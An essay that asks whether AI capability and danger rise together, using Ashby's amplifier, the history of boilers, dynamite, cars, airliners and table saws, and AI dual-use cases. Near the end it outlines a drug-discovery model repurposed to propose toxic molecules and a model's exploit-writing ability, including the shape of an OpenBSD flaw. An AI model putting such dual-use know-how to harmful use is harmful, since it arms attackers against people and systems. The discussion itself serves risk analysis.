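# AI as a force multiplier: do capability and danger come together?

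## What does it mean to call AI a force multiplier?

A force multiplier is anything that increases the effect a person or group can produce with a given effort. The term comes from military writing, where radios or night-vision equipment let a small unit do the work of a larger one. People now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that write software, answer technical questions and carry out office work. They usually explain it by comparing AI to older technologies that multiply what people can do, such as levers, engines, power tools, electricity and nuclear reactors. This comparison often leads people to conclude that a more useful AI system must be more dangerous, because a machine that multiplies whatever its user does also multiplies the harm.

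To call AI a force multiplier is to make the coupling claim, which says that the capability of a general-purpose technology and its danger rise together. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, such as steam power, electricity or computing. Capability means what a system can do when given a task. It differs from power, the ability to change the world, which also depends on access, resources and permission. A brilliant chemist in a locked room, for example, is very capable but has hardly any power. On one reading the coupling claim is nearly a truism, but its terms are imprecise. "Multiplier" covers devices that work in quite different ways, and "danger" covers several quantities that need not rise or fall together.

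### Levers, amplifiers and sieves

An ideal lever adds no energy. Push its long arm down one metre with a force of 100 newtons, and a short arm a tenth of the length lifts a load of 1,000 newtons by ten centimetres. Force times distance comes to 100 joules on each side; the user has traded distance for force. So the damage anyone can do with a lever alone has a ceiling, which is the work their own muscles can put in. (Levering a boulder off a cliff breaks the ceiling, but then the energy comes from the boulder's height, and the lever has become the trigger of something else.)

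In a power amplifier, a small signal controls a large supply of power. A crane driver moves a handle with a pound or so of force, and a motor with its own source of energy lifts half a ton. None of the driver's effort goes into the load. Medieval engineers could fairly have objected that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby answered this objection in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) with the example of a stoker. Energy is conserved when the stoker shovels coal into a furnace, and again when the coal burns, raises steam and turns the wheels of a factory. But the amounts of energy in the two stages can vary almost independently, so the stoker's small effort can control a very large output. Ashby estimated that a workman of his day had a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one horsepower,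 a gain of ten thousand. The damage someone can do with an amplifier therefore depends on the size of the supply and who can reach the controls, rather than on the operator's own strength.

Ashby wanted the same thing for thought. With an amplifier of that ratio, he wrote, a brain-worker could bring an IQ of a million to his problems. That number is meaningless, since an IQ score records where a person stands among other people, but the mechanism he proposed is much more precise. On his account, solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of candidates, and candidates are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify the equation. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, with their left and right turns read as a code, produce that sequence more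 than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce the false variants just as readily, so the hard part is selection, which can proceed in stages, as the stoker's energy does.

Ashby's example is a telephone call. A man who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and picks Green, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits (the base-two logarithm of 50,000). One bit of selection has brought about 15.6. A gardener does the same when he picks a sieve to sort stones for him. Ashby also described a working machine based on this principle, the homeostat, which consisted of four boxes of components acting on one another. It tried settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until four needles came to rest at the centre. The designer had specified the resting condition without foreseeing which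 settings would meet it. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared such a machine to the engine of a bulldozer, and people have made the same comparison ever since.

Current AI systems are more like a sieve, which selects, than a bulldozer, which adds force. A user who types one sentence can get back a program of several hundred lines, which the system selected from more possible programs than anyone could list, while the user chose only among a handful of requests. Comparing AI to an engine hides a source of danger, which is that the user no longer picks the means. Ashby imagined asking a machine for an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A police state might meet all three conditions. Ashby noted that how much the person has selected depends on the other conditions they could have named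 but did not.

The gain also depends on the problem, and the same device can multiply effort enormously on one problem and do nothing for another. Ashby spent the second half of his paper on how long the search would take. With a thousand components of a hundred possibilities each, testing every combination would take 100 to the power of 1,000 trials, which no computer will ever finish. If the searcher can settle the components one at a time, the search takes 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one a second. Anyone who says that AI multiplies human effort tenfold should therefore specify the task.

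### Three readings of one claim

On the *ability reading*, a system that can do more useful things can therefore do more harmful things. *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes how researchers redirected a drug-discovery model towards poisons and had 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. But if gains differ from problem to problem, the chemistry example doesn't show that the ability reading holds in general. A system might get much better at translating novels without getting any better at designing toxins.

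On the *severity reading*, the worst harm a system could cause grows with its capability. CeSIA's textbook gives the simplest version, describing technology as "an amplifier of intentions" whose effects reach further as it improves. In its examples, one person could harm perhaps 5 people with a rock, about 100 with a bomb some centuries ago, and about 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. A nuclear winter today would affect almost 5 billion people, and AI could affect everyone if it overshadows all earlier technology.

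The figures are rough illustrations and should carry little weight. The list includes only weapons, though vaccines and anaesthetics improved over the same centuries. The 1945 figure is also attributed to one person, but the bomb needed a state's industrial programme and air force, so the number measures power in the sense above far more than what the device gave any individual. CeSIA makes a better point alongside the list, which is that the more widely such a technology spreads, the more likely it is that one of its many owners will use it for devastation, and one may be enough. But this point is about who has access to the technology, which people can decide.

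On the *expected-harm reading*, the probability of harm multiplied by its size grows with capability. This is probably what most people mean when they call one technology more dangerous than another. Either this reading or the severity reading can be true while the other is false.

Suppose an AI system multiplies the effects of each use by *k*, and each use has probability *p* of being harmful. The cause might be misuse, where a person intends the harm, or misalignment, where the system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. If a harmful use does one unit of damage at *k* = 1, the expected harm per use is *p* times *k*.

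| | Weaker system | Stronger system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier *k* | 1 | 10 | ten times larger |
| Chance of a harmful use *p* | 1% | 0.05% | twenty times smaller |
| Worst case for one use | 1 unit | 10 units | ten times larger |
| Expected harm per use | 0.01 units | 0.005 units | halved |

Expected harm falls whenever *p* shrinks by a larger factor than *k* grows. If *p* varies as *k* to the power of −*a*, expected harm varies as *k* to the power of 1 − *a*, so as *k* grows, harm falls if *a* is above one and rises if *a* is below one. In the table, *a* is about 1.3, but its value doesn't follow from the idea of a multiplier. A more capable system may follow its instructions more faithfully, which raises *a*, and may also attract more people who want to misuse it, which lowers *a*.

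Total harm also depends on how often people use a system. If each use of the stronger system is half as dangerous as before, but people use it a hundred times as often, total expected harm rises fiftyfold. Someone who cites the falling accident rate and someone who cites the rising total harm can therefore both be right.

A worse weakness of the sum is that an expected value is an average. An average is a good guide over a long run of trials, where gains in some make up for losses in others, but a failure that nobody can undo ends the run. Suppose a town can recover from any single harm of up to five units, but from nothing larger. It can recover from every failure of the weaker system, but not from even one failure of the stronger system. The stronger system has a 0.05% chance of failing per use, so the chance of ruin over a thousand uses is about 39%, compared with zero for the weaker system,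 even though the table shows half as much expected harm per use.

One can reasonably correct the arithmetic by counting a ruinous failure as far worse than ten units, since it also takes away everything the town would have gone on to do. But then harm no longer grows in proportion to *k*, and the answer depends almost entirely on the number chosen for ruin. The value of *p* is also uncertain. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 independent trials in a row without a failure, under conditions that match real use. Engineers learned much of what they know about ordinary machines from accidents, but they can't learn that way when the first accident leaves no chance to try again.

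### Testing a comparison: the power tool

So the coupling claim needs evidence about *p*, about *k* and about which abilities come together. People often argue for it by comparison, and some comparisons are much better than others. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. An argument from analogy uses that similarity to infer something new about the less familiar case.

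*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the terms used to judge arguments by analogy. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one, and the argument's conclusion is always about one of these features. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse put the two cases in a table with a column for each, where the rows match similar features and the columns show the causal relations within each case.

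Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour occur in groups is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causally related, in the familiar case, to the inferred feature. Bartha thinks this is too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and he knew of no cause that connected those properties to the attraction. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the familiar case, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the inferred one. There must also be no critical difference that would prevent the same connection from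 holding in the new case.

"AI is like a power tool" is a good test case because it is such an ordinary comparison. A columnist for Philanthropy Daily compared AI to a gas-powered hedge clipper and listed five similarities: it can be overkill, it can hurt a careless user, it saves a practised user time, it is only as good as its user, and it can permanently ruin delicate work. These similarities are sorted below using Keynes's scheme, together with the features that matter for the coupling claim.

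| Power tool | AI system | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the user's effort | Does the same, by very different amounts on different tasks | Positive |
| The same blade cuts branch or hand | Often similar: skill at finding software flaws serves repair and attack | Positive |
| Harm stays within reach of the blade | Anyone can copy and spread the output at almost no cost | Negative |
| Stops when the user lets go | Some systems carry on, choosing their own steps | Negative |
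| Has no way to refuse a cut | Developers can train a system to refuse some requests | Negative |
| A stronger motor makes a slip worse | The point at issue | Neutral |

The clipper's power and danger are mechanically connected because one motor drives one blade, which delivers its energy to whatever it meets. The counterpart in AI would be a single ability that produces both helpful and harmful results. Many abilities seem to work this way, so the comparison lends some support to the ability reading, though the possibility that an AI will refuse a request weakens that support.

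The tool comparison gives less support to the severity reading, and if anything it makes the worst case look too small, since a clipper cannot injure anyone in the next street. It gives no support to the expected-harm reading. The number of people a type of tool injures depends on guards, training and how many people buy one, so even for ordinary machines it does not simply follow the size of the motor. The columnist's remark that a tool is only as good as the person wielding it does not hold for a system that takes many steps without a person controlling it.

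### Choosing comparisons, and doing without them

The columnist admits to choosing a hedge clipper because the answer had to "split the difference between complacency and catastrophizing". That is choosing a comparison for its mood, and there are many others to choose from. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for policymakers, collected 55 metaphors for AI. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025), Maas sorted them into five groups by the aspect of AI they emphasize: what it is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what it brings about unintentionally.

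Maas also traced the influence of these metaphors through five stages, including innovation, academic research and regulators' agendas. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, he thinks no term is strictly right or wrong, but that the choice could shape policy. For example, before looking at any AI system, a lawmaker who pictures a power tool will think of safety guards and product liability, while one who pictures a weapon will think of licences and bans.

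Matthew Barnett, who has written widely on AI forecasting, goes further, arguing that people should largely stop using analogies in arguments about AI risk. He says that speakers offer them as illustrations, but listeners take them as models of how AI behaves, including details that nobody has defended. His examples include comparisons with an alien species, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. His best example comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but may tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have served equally well. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a good upbringing might fail, but it gives no reason to think that failure is likely, so a listener who comes away more worried is reacting to the choice of animal.

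He still accepts analogies that explain a new concept, and the use of a class of similar cases to estimate how often something happens. For such estimates, he wants a search for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the pattern.

Several readers defended the use of analogies. One pointed out that the AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, so there are no facts about them to consult instead. Barnett expects AI systems to grow up inside human society, shaped by consumer demand and regulation, and he calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. His critic answered that this is also informal reasoning from familiar things, with the comparison left unstated, and that an explicit analogy at least gives an opponent something specific to criticize. Others said that analogies help two people quickly find where they disagree, and that most audiences need them. The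 most practical suggestion was to present a plausible rival alongside any analogy and explain why the preferred one fits better.

That suggestion is easy to follow and would have improved the hedge clipper example. It does not make analogies evidence of likelihood, though, and on that point Barnett has the stronger argument. A single well-chosen machine can show how capability and danger might be tied together. To show that they usually are, we would have to count cases among all kinds of machines that grew more powerful, including lifts and airliners as well as bombs, whether or not they became safer.

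## Does more power mean more danger in ordinary machines?

Physics gives a good reason to expect that a stronger machine will be a more dangerous one. In 1961 James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, wrote that injuries "can be produced only by some energy interchange", and he listed five forms of energy that can do it: mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. William Haddon, a doctor who later ran the US government's road safety agency, reached the same idea three months afterwards without having read Gibson. As Haddon explained in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), earlier researchers had blamed the wrong things, such as a loose floorboard or a glass door. In malaria, the mosquito only carries the parasite that makes people ill. In the same way, a car or a hot rivet only carries the energy that does the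 damage. (Drowning and poisoning don't quite fit, and Haddon treated them as cases where something interferes with the body's own use of energy.)

If this is right, the energy that does a machine's work is also the energy that injures people. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 1,500-kilogram car has about 135 kilojoules at 30 miles an hour and about 540 at 60. Doubling the speed halves the travel time but quadruples the energy released in a crash, so on this account danger should grow faster than usefulness.

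But how badly someone is hurt also depends on how the body is stopped. In 1942 Hugh De Haven, a founder of modern crash research, published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. The US Air Force doctor John Stapp later rode a rocket sled that went from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds. He had no permanent injury, according to *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974). Each kilogram of his body lost about 440 times as much kinetic energy as it would in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. He survived because straps held him in place and he stopped over roughly 200 metres, whereas a head that hits a dashboard stops within centimetres.

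Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies*, set out ten ways to reduce the harm energy causes. Two are to avoid creating the hazard and to create less of it, for example by lowering speed limits. Two more are to prevent the energy's release, as timber props do in a mine, and to slow it, as brakes do. People can also keep away from the hazard in space or time, by using a footbridge or evacuating, or put a barrier in between, such as a surgeon's gloves. Engineers can change the hazard itself, for example by installing roadside poles that snap when a car hits them, or strengthen whatever it strikes, as builders do in earthquake zones. The last two are to limit damage already under way, by rescuing people, and to repair it afterwards.

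Only the first two of these strategies necessarily reduce the machine's useful power. Better brakes and a padded dashboard, for example, don't make a car slower. The energy model supports the ability reading of the coupling claim, since the same motor does useful and harmful work. It also supports the severity reading, since a bigger store of energy can do more damage at worst. It doesn't settle the expected-harm reading, because expected harm depends on how well people use the other eight strategies.

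### Steam boilers

James Watt held a view of steam engines much like the coupling claim. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson tells the story in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built engines that ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he expected more explosions. His opposition only delayed its use. After the partners' patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon had high-pressure designs. When American steamboats adopted these engines, boilers often blew up, and the explosions scalded passengers or threw them overboard to drown.

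So Watt's forecast came true, but only part of it stayed true. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) compiled yearly rates of explosions and deaths for the western rivers and estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying the rates by the distances gives the counts in this table.

| Western river steamboats | 1825–29 | 1856–60 |
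|---|---|---|
| Person-miles travelled | 449 million | 13.7 billion |
| Boiler explosions | 17 | 25 |
| Deaths from explosions | 88 | 402 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 38 | 1.8 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 196 | 29 |
| Deaths per explosion | 5 | 16 |

Over these thirty years the boats gained power, and many came to carry two engines fed by as many as seven boilers. The risk of dying in an explosion fell almost sevenfold per mile traveled, which counts against the expected-harm reading if harm is measured per mile. But boats had grown and carried more passengers, so each explosion killed about three times as many people, which supports the severity reading. Total deaths rose more than fourfold. The worst case came in 1865, when three boilers on the *Sultana* exploded upriver from Memphis with more than 2,200 people aboard and over 1,500 died, according to *The True Harnessing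 of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

Leveson's essay describes two early safety devices for steam boilers: valves that let steam out when pressure rose too high, and lead plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing anyway, partly because engineers didn't understand what happened inside a boiler. Many thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved this. Their funding may have been the first federal research grant. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

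One cause of steamboat explosions was low water in the boilers. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where crews kept the fires burning to save time. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Around 1850, owners widely adopted a separate pump, called the "doctor", that worked while the boat was docked.

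In 1838 Congress passed a law that required inspections every six months but gave inspectors no standards to apply, and owners paid them five dollars a visit. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the law. In 1852 Congress created a federal inspection service that licensed engineers and tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Explosion deaths on the western rivers fell from 238 in 1852 to 10 in 1853. One of the law's promoters boasted in *Scientific American*'s "The New Steamboat Law" that the Mississippi and its tributaries had not lost a single passenger since the law took effect, but explosions killed 114 people the next year.

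The economists also projected the trend from before 1852 to estimate what would have happened without the second law. In 1853 the projected rate of explosions was more than four times the actual rate, but by 1860 it was less than twice. The projection is rough because it uses only 27 yearly figures, but it suggests that the law sped up an improvement already under way, most of which came from boatbuilders and mechanics making small changes.

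The problem lasted much longer on land. Typical working pressure rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. The United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, and more than 2,000 exploded during the 1880s. That is about one boiler in 500 each year, or more, since fewer were in use earlier in the decade. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted rules on pressure and construction, and ASME published its first national code in 1914, over the protests of some manufacturers. Many power stations now run boilers at more than 3,200 psi, and explosions on the scale of Brockton have become rare.

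### Dynamite

Explosives followed a different course, because a change that made them safer to work with also made them more useful for killing. Nitroglycerin was powerful but went off unpredictably. An explosion killed Alfred Nobel's brother Emil in 1864 while he was trying to stabilize it. Alfred found that people could handle nitroglycerin safely if it was soaked into a powdery earth made from fossil algae, and he patented the mixture as dynamite in 1867. In Haddon's terms, he had changed the basic qualities of the hazard. The earth made up about a quarter of the mixture and did not itself explode, so dynamite had a little less energy per kilogram than pure nitroglycerin but was much easier to control.

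Dynamite was now portable enough for miners and tunnellers to carry around, which meant that anyone else could carry it too. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), an essay in a technology newsletter, says dynamite helped the Prussians destroy French fortifications in 1870 and started a wave of assassinations that lasted until the First World War. Nobel had predicted that a weapon able to destroy whole armies instantly would force them to make peace.

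This strongly supports the ability reading. The same chemical stability that protected workers at the rock face let an assassin carry dynamite in his coat, and no adjustment to the mixture could have kept one and removed the other. Dynamite's effect on expected harm is much harder to judge. It surely prevented many accidents of the kind that killed Emil Nobel, but comparing those with the harm from its use in war and murder would require counts of both, which the essay doesn't give.

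### Cars

The longest good record of a machine that became safer per use while killing more people overall comes from American roads. Langlois and colleagues reprint the National Safety Council's death rates up to 1987. The yearly totals in the table and the rate for 2023 come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

| | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Deaths a year, roughly |
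|---|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 18.2 | 21,000 |
| 1957 | 6.0 | 37,000 |
| 1967 | 5.5 | 51,000 |
| 1977 | 3.4 | 48,000 |
| 1987 | 2.6 | 46,000 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 41,000 |

A Ford Model T had 20 horsepower, and the average new American car or light truck now has more than 250. Over the same period, the death rate per mile fell by more than 90%. Total deaths still rose for half a century because people drove so much more, peaking at about 55,000 in 1972. The expected-harm reading is therefore wrong for a single mile of driving, though it fit the national total until the 1970s and hasn't since.

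Two-thirds of the fall in the rate came before 1957, when there were no federal safety standards for vehicles. Better roads, street lighting and more experienced drivers probably account for much of that early fall. Later improvements owe more to Haddon's approach of making crashes survivable, on the assumption that people would go on crashing. Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* cites an estimate that the federal standards saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. No estimate of what would have happened without the standards can be that exact, but even half that number would be a large effect.

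Haddon argued that "passive" measures, which work without any effort from the person they protect, do much better than "active" ones. Baker and Haddon give some good evidence for this. In a town with two separate television cables, researchers repeatedly showed expert-made seat belt advertisements on one cable, but its viewers did not wear their belts any more often. Buzzers and warning lights had no substantial effect either. Cars that would not start until people in the front seats had fastened their belts raised use from about a quarter of drivers to about half, but the other half found ways around the lock. An airbag works without the driver's cooperation, and it helps a drunk driver as much as a sober one.

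### Airliners

Airliners are the best case against the expected-harm reading. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die on it. The risk fell every decade, from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–17. By 2018–22 it was one in 13.7 million, a roughly 39-fold improvement. Total deaths also fell, even though passenger numbers grew several times over, so the improvement, unlike that of cars, does not depend on measuring harm per use.

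The worst possible crash became much worse over the history of flight. A fully loaded Boeing 747 at cruising speed carries about 200 times the kinetic energy of a DC-3, the standard airliner of the late 1930s, and many more people. In 1977 two 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and killed 583 people, far more than two DC-3s could carry. Danger therefore rose with capability if it means the severity of the worst crash, but not if it means expected harm. Airlines kept expected harm down by making large crashes extremely rare. They had strong reasons to do so, since a crash frightens away customers and brings in investigators who can ground a whole fleet. As crashes became rarer, investigators relied more on flight recorders and pilots' reports of near misses, which taught them about failures that had killed nobody.

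Public opinion was a poor guide to how dangerous machines were. Langlois and colleagues note that Americans in the 1980s thought flying was becoming more dangerous when it was becoming safer.

### Table saws

A table saw is a direct test of whether a machine's useful ability can be separated from its danger, because a blade that cuts wood will also cut a hand. Around 2000, Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, designed a saw that stops when the blade touches skin, without making the motor weaker. The saw runs a weak electrical signal through the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a finger conducts electricity and changes it at once. A spring then drives an aluminium block into the teeth, and the blade stops within about five milliseconds, usually leaving only a small cut.

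The brake separates the saw's useful ability from its harmful one by stopping the blade when it touches flesh but not when it cuts wood, though this works only under certain conditions. Very wet timber can trigger the brake, so the saw has a switch that turns the system off. The brake also depends on a difference between wood and flesh that can be measured at the moment of contact. A sensor in a kitchen knife's handle would find no similar difference between a cook's hand and a murderer's.

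The saw's history also shows how slowly a good safeguard can spread. Large manufacturers declined to license the design, and Gass's company, SawStop, began selling its own saws in 2004. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that in 2015 blades injured about 30,000 people badly enough to need emergency treatment. In 2017, thirteen years after the first brake went on sale, the commission proposed a standard that would in effect require one. The brake greatly reduces expected harm, but only for people using saws that have it.

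### Why the danger fell

Boilers, cars and airliners became safer per use partly because their failures were frequent enough to study and small enough for each industry to survive. An exploding boiler could destroy a boat, but river traffic carried on and other owners could change their pumps. The thousands of boiler explosions in the nineteenth century had "locally focused" consequences, as ASME puts it in a history of its code, and all but one or two attracted little attention elsewhere.

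It also helped that people could find out why machines failed. Steam engineers who didn't know why boilers burst relied on valves and plugs that didn't prevent every explosion. Haddon thought that knowing the cause mattered less than it seems, and he had good examples. Pasteurizing milk protects people even if nobody knows which germs it contains, and insulation on a wire works whatever the reason someone touched it. A barrier between people and a hazard can make up for ignorance of causes, as long as it covers every way the hazard might reach them. A safety valve didn't do this, because it only relieved high pressure, and the Franklin Institute showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

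The physical hazards in boilers and car crashes don't adapt to safety measures. Once engineers had prevented one kind of boiler failure, it stayed prevented. But drivers can adapt. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drive more recklessly and cancel out the benefit. Some surely do, but the long fall in deaths per mile is hard to explain if the benefit is completely cancelled out. Bombers who use dynamite are the clearest exception. They want to do harm, so they look for whatever the safety measures have missed, and the chemistry Nobel used to solve the problem of accidental explosions doesn't stop them.

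The remaining condition is that someone other than the victim had to bear the cost. Courts did little to shift the cost of steamboat explosions onto owners. The 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Congress dropped the provision in 1852 at the owners' request. The new inspectors did put pressure on owners, because they could order changes to a boat at any time. Car manufacturers fought requirements for automatic crash protection for more than twelve years, arguing that safety was the driver's responsibility. The injured and their insurers carried most of the cost of table saw accidents, so manufacturers had little reason to hurry to make the saws safer.

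All of this took a long time. More than a century passed between the first high-pressure engines and the first ASME code. Steamboat explosions killed an estimated 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848, before an effective law was in place. Official yearly totals for American roads since 1899 add up to nearly four million deaths, the great majority of them after the death rate per mile had begun to fall.

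## Can an AI system keep its useful abilities and lose the harmful ones?

An AI developer who wants to keep a system's useful abilities and remove its harmful ones needs a detectable difference between the two. That difference might lie in the text the system learns from, in the request a user types, or in who the user is. Developers have found workable differences in some subjects, mostly in biology. They have found very little in others, and some writers argue that no such difference exists for the most valuable kinds of knowledge.

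### Why help and harm might share a source

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, made the broadest version of that argument in a 2025 essay. He wrote that deep understanding of reality "is intrinsically dual use". His example is quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, which led to semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons. He expects the same of artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at almost any mental task and can act in the physical world. People will want such systems to discover as much as possible, and some discoveries close to the useful ones will be dangerous.

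He also thinks restrictions on such systems will not last. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a well-defined goal, and experiments can measure how well a system meets it. The line between safe and dangerous truths exists only by agreement, and an army, a company and a group of volunteer programmers will draw it in different places.

The quantum mechanics example proves less than it seems to, because the general theory wasn't enough to build a bomb. Bomb-makers also needed particular facts about how certain heavy atoms split, as well as uranium or plutonium. Nielsen himself mentions Ted Taylor, an American weapons designer who believed that a very simple home-made bomb was possible. Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to draw up plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because the material is so hard to get.

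Mirror bacteria, another of Nielsen's examples, count against his claim. They would be copies of ordinary bacteria with every molecule reversed, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the scientists working towards them saw the danger, published a warning in *Science* and stopped that work, but kept the rest of molecular biology. One reader of the essay similarly replied that physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, so a system clever enough to find dangerous technologies might also foresee them, and developers could train it to leave them alone. But part of Nielsen's claim remains serious. General understanding can be used for both good and harm, and avoiding a particular dangerous use depends on everyone who has that understanding wanting to avoid it.

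AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, presents a related argument in *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity even if every system does exactly what its user asks, because it will speed up the development of other technologies that would threaten humanity if anyone developed them, such as engineered plagues, and bring them within reach of more people.

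One version of this argument is about unpopular projects. A plan to kill a great many people has always needed helpers, and most people would refuse to help or would try to stop it. AI could do the work in their place. The harmful ability here is the ordinary ability to do office and laboratory work for whoever asks, not special knowledge of poisons or viruses, and a developer who removed it would have no product left. AI Impacts also lists replies. More mental labour should speed up protective work too, many technologies accelerate progress in general, and the arguments include no estimate of how large the effect is. The last reply is fair, and more argument won't answer it.

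The problem can arise without anyone intending harm. In John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a user asks GPT-N, an imagined descendant of OpenAI's GPT models, to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have told him that it could, but nothing in his request prompted it to mention this. Other people work it out, and by then nobody can take the plans back, so anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

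Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, compares such a system to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. That is usually good enough for a saw, because anyone can see the danger. But people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, where they don't know which questions to ask. He would rather have designers build in the check once, as with the saw's brake, than rely on every user to remember it. A filter for would-be bomb-makers wouldn't have helped, because the user sincerely asked for a way to generate electricity.

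Readers raised several objections to the story. One said that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how things go wrong, and that AI could help them keep learning. Another pointed out that a truck driver had built a replica of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, but home-made bombs have not followed because getting the materials and avoiding detection are also obstacles. The story avoids this objection by assuming that the generator's owner already has whatever the bomb needs. The most useful suggestion was a system that keeps talking to the user until he understands what his request would do to the world. Such a system would keep its useful ability, but it would have to be capable enough to foresee that the request would lead to a bomb.

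### Poisons and software flaws

An AI system's useful and harmful abilities can come from the same source. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Fabio Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes a drug-discovery model that proposed new molecules and scored them, with a reward for a predicted medical effect and a penalty for predicted toxicity. When the researchers turned the penalty into a reward, the model produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. The company couldn't have removed the model's ability to recognise toxicity and kept a good product, because the model needed that ability to avoid recommending poisonous medicines. The toxicity scores were only predictions, and nobody made the molecules.

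Software gives stronger evidence that useful and harmful abilities develop together. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained it for this, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision. In one test, they asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox web browser, already fixed in its next version, into working attacks, called exploits. The company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program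 overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A flaw it found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows why. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD keeps a list of the pieces of data that one computer has sent and another has not yet confirmed. Code added in 1998 checked where a confirmed range ended but not where it began. This was harmless by itself, but combined with a second mistake and the way computer arithmetic wraps round at very large numbers, it let an attacker crash the machine remotely. To be sure of repairing the flaw, a programmer has to work through the same chain of reasoning that an attacker needs to cause the crash. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*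 that a published fix also helps attackers find the flaw, which remains on every computer that hasn't installed the fix.

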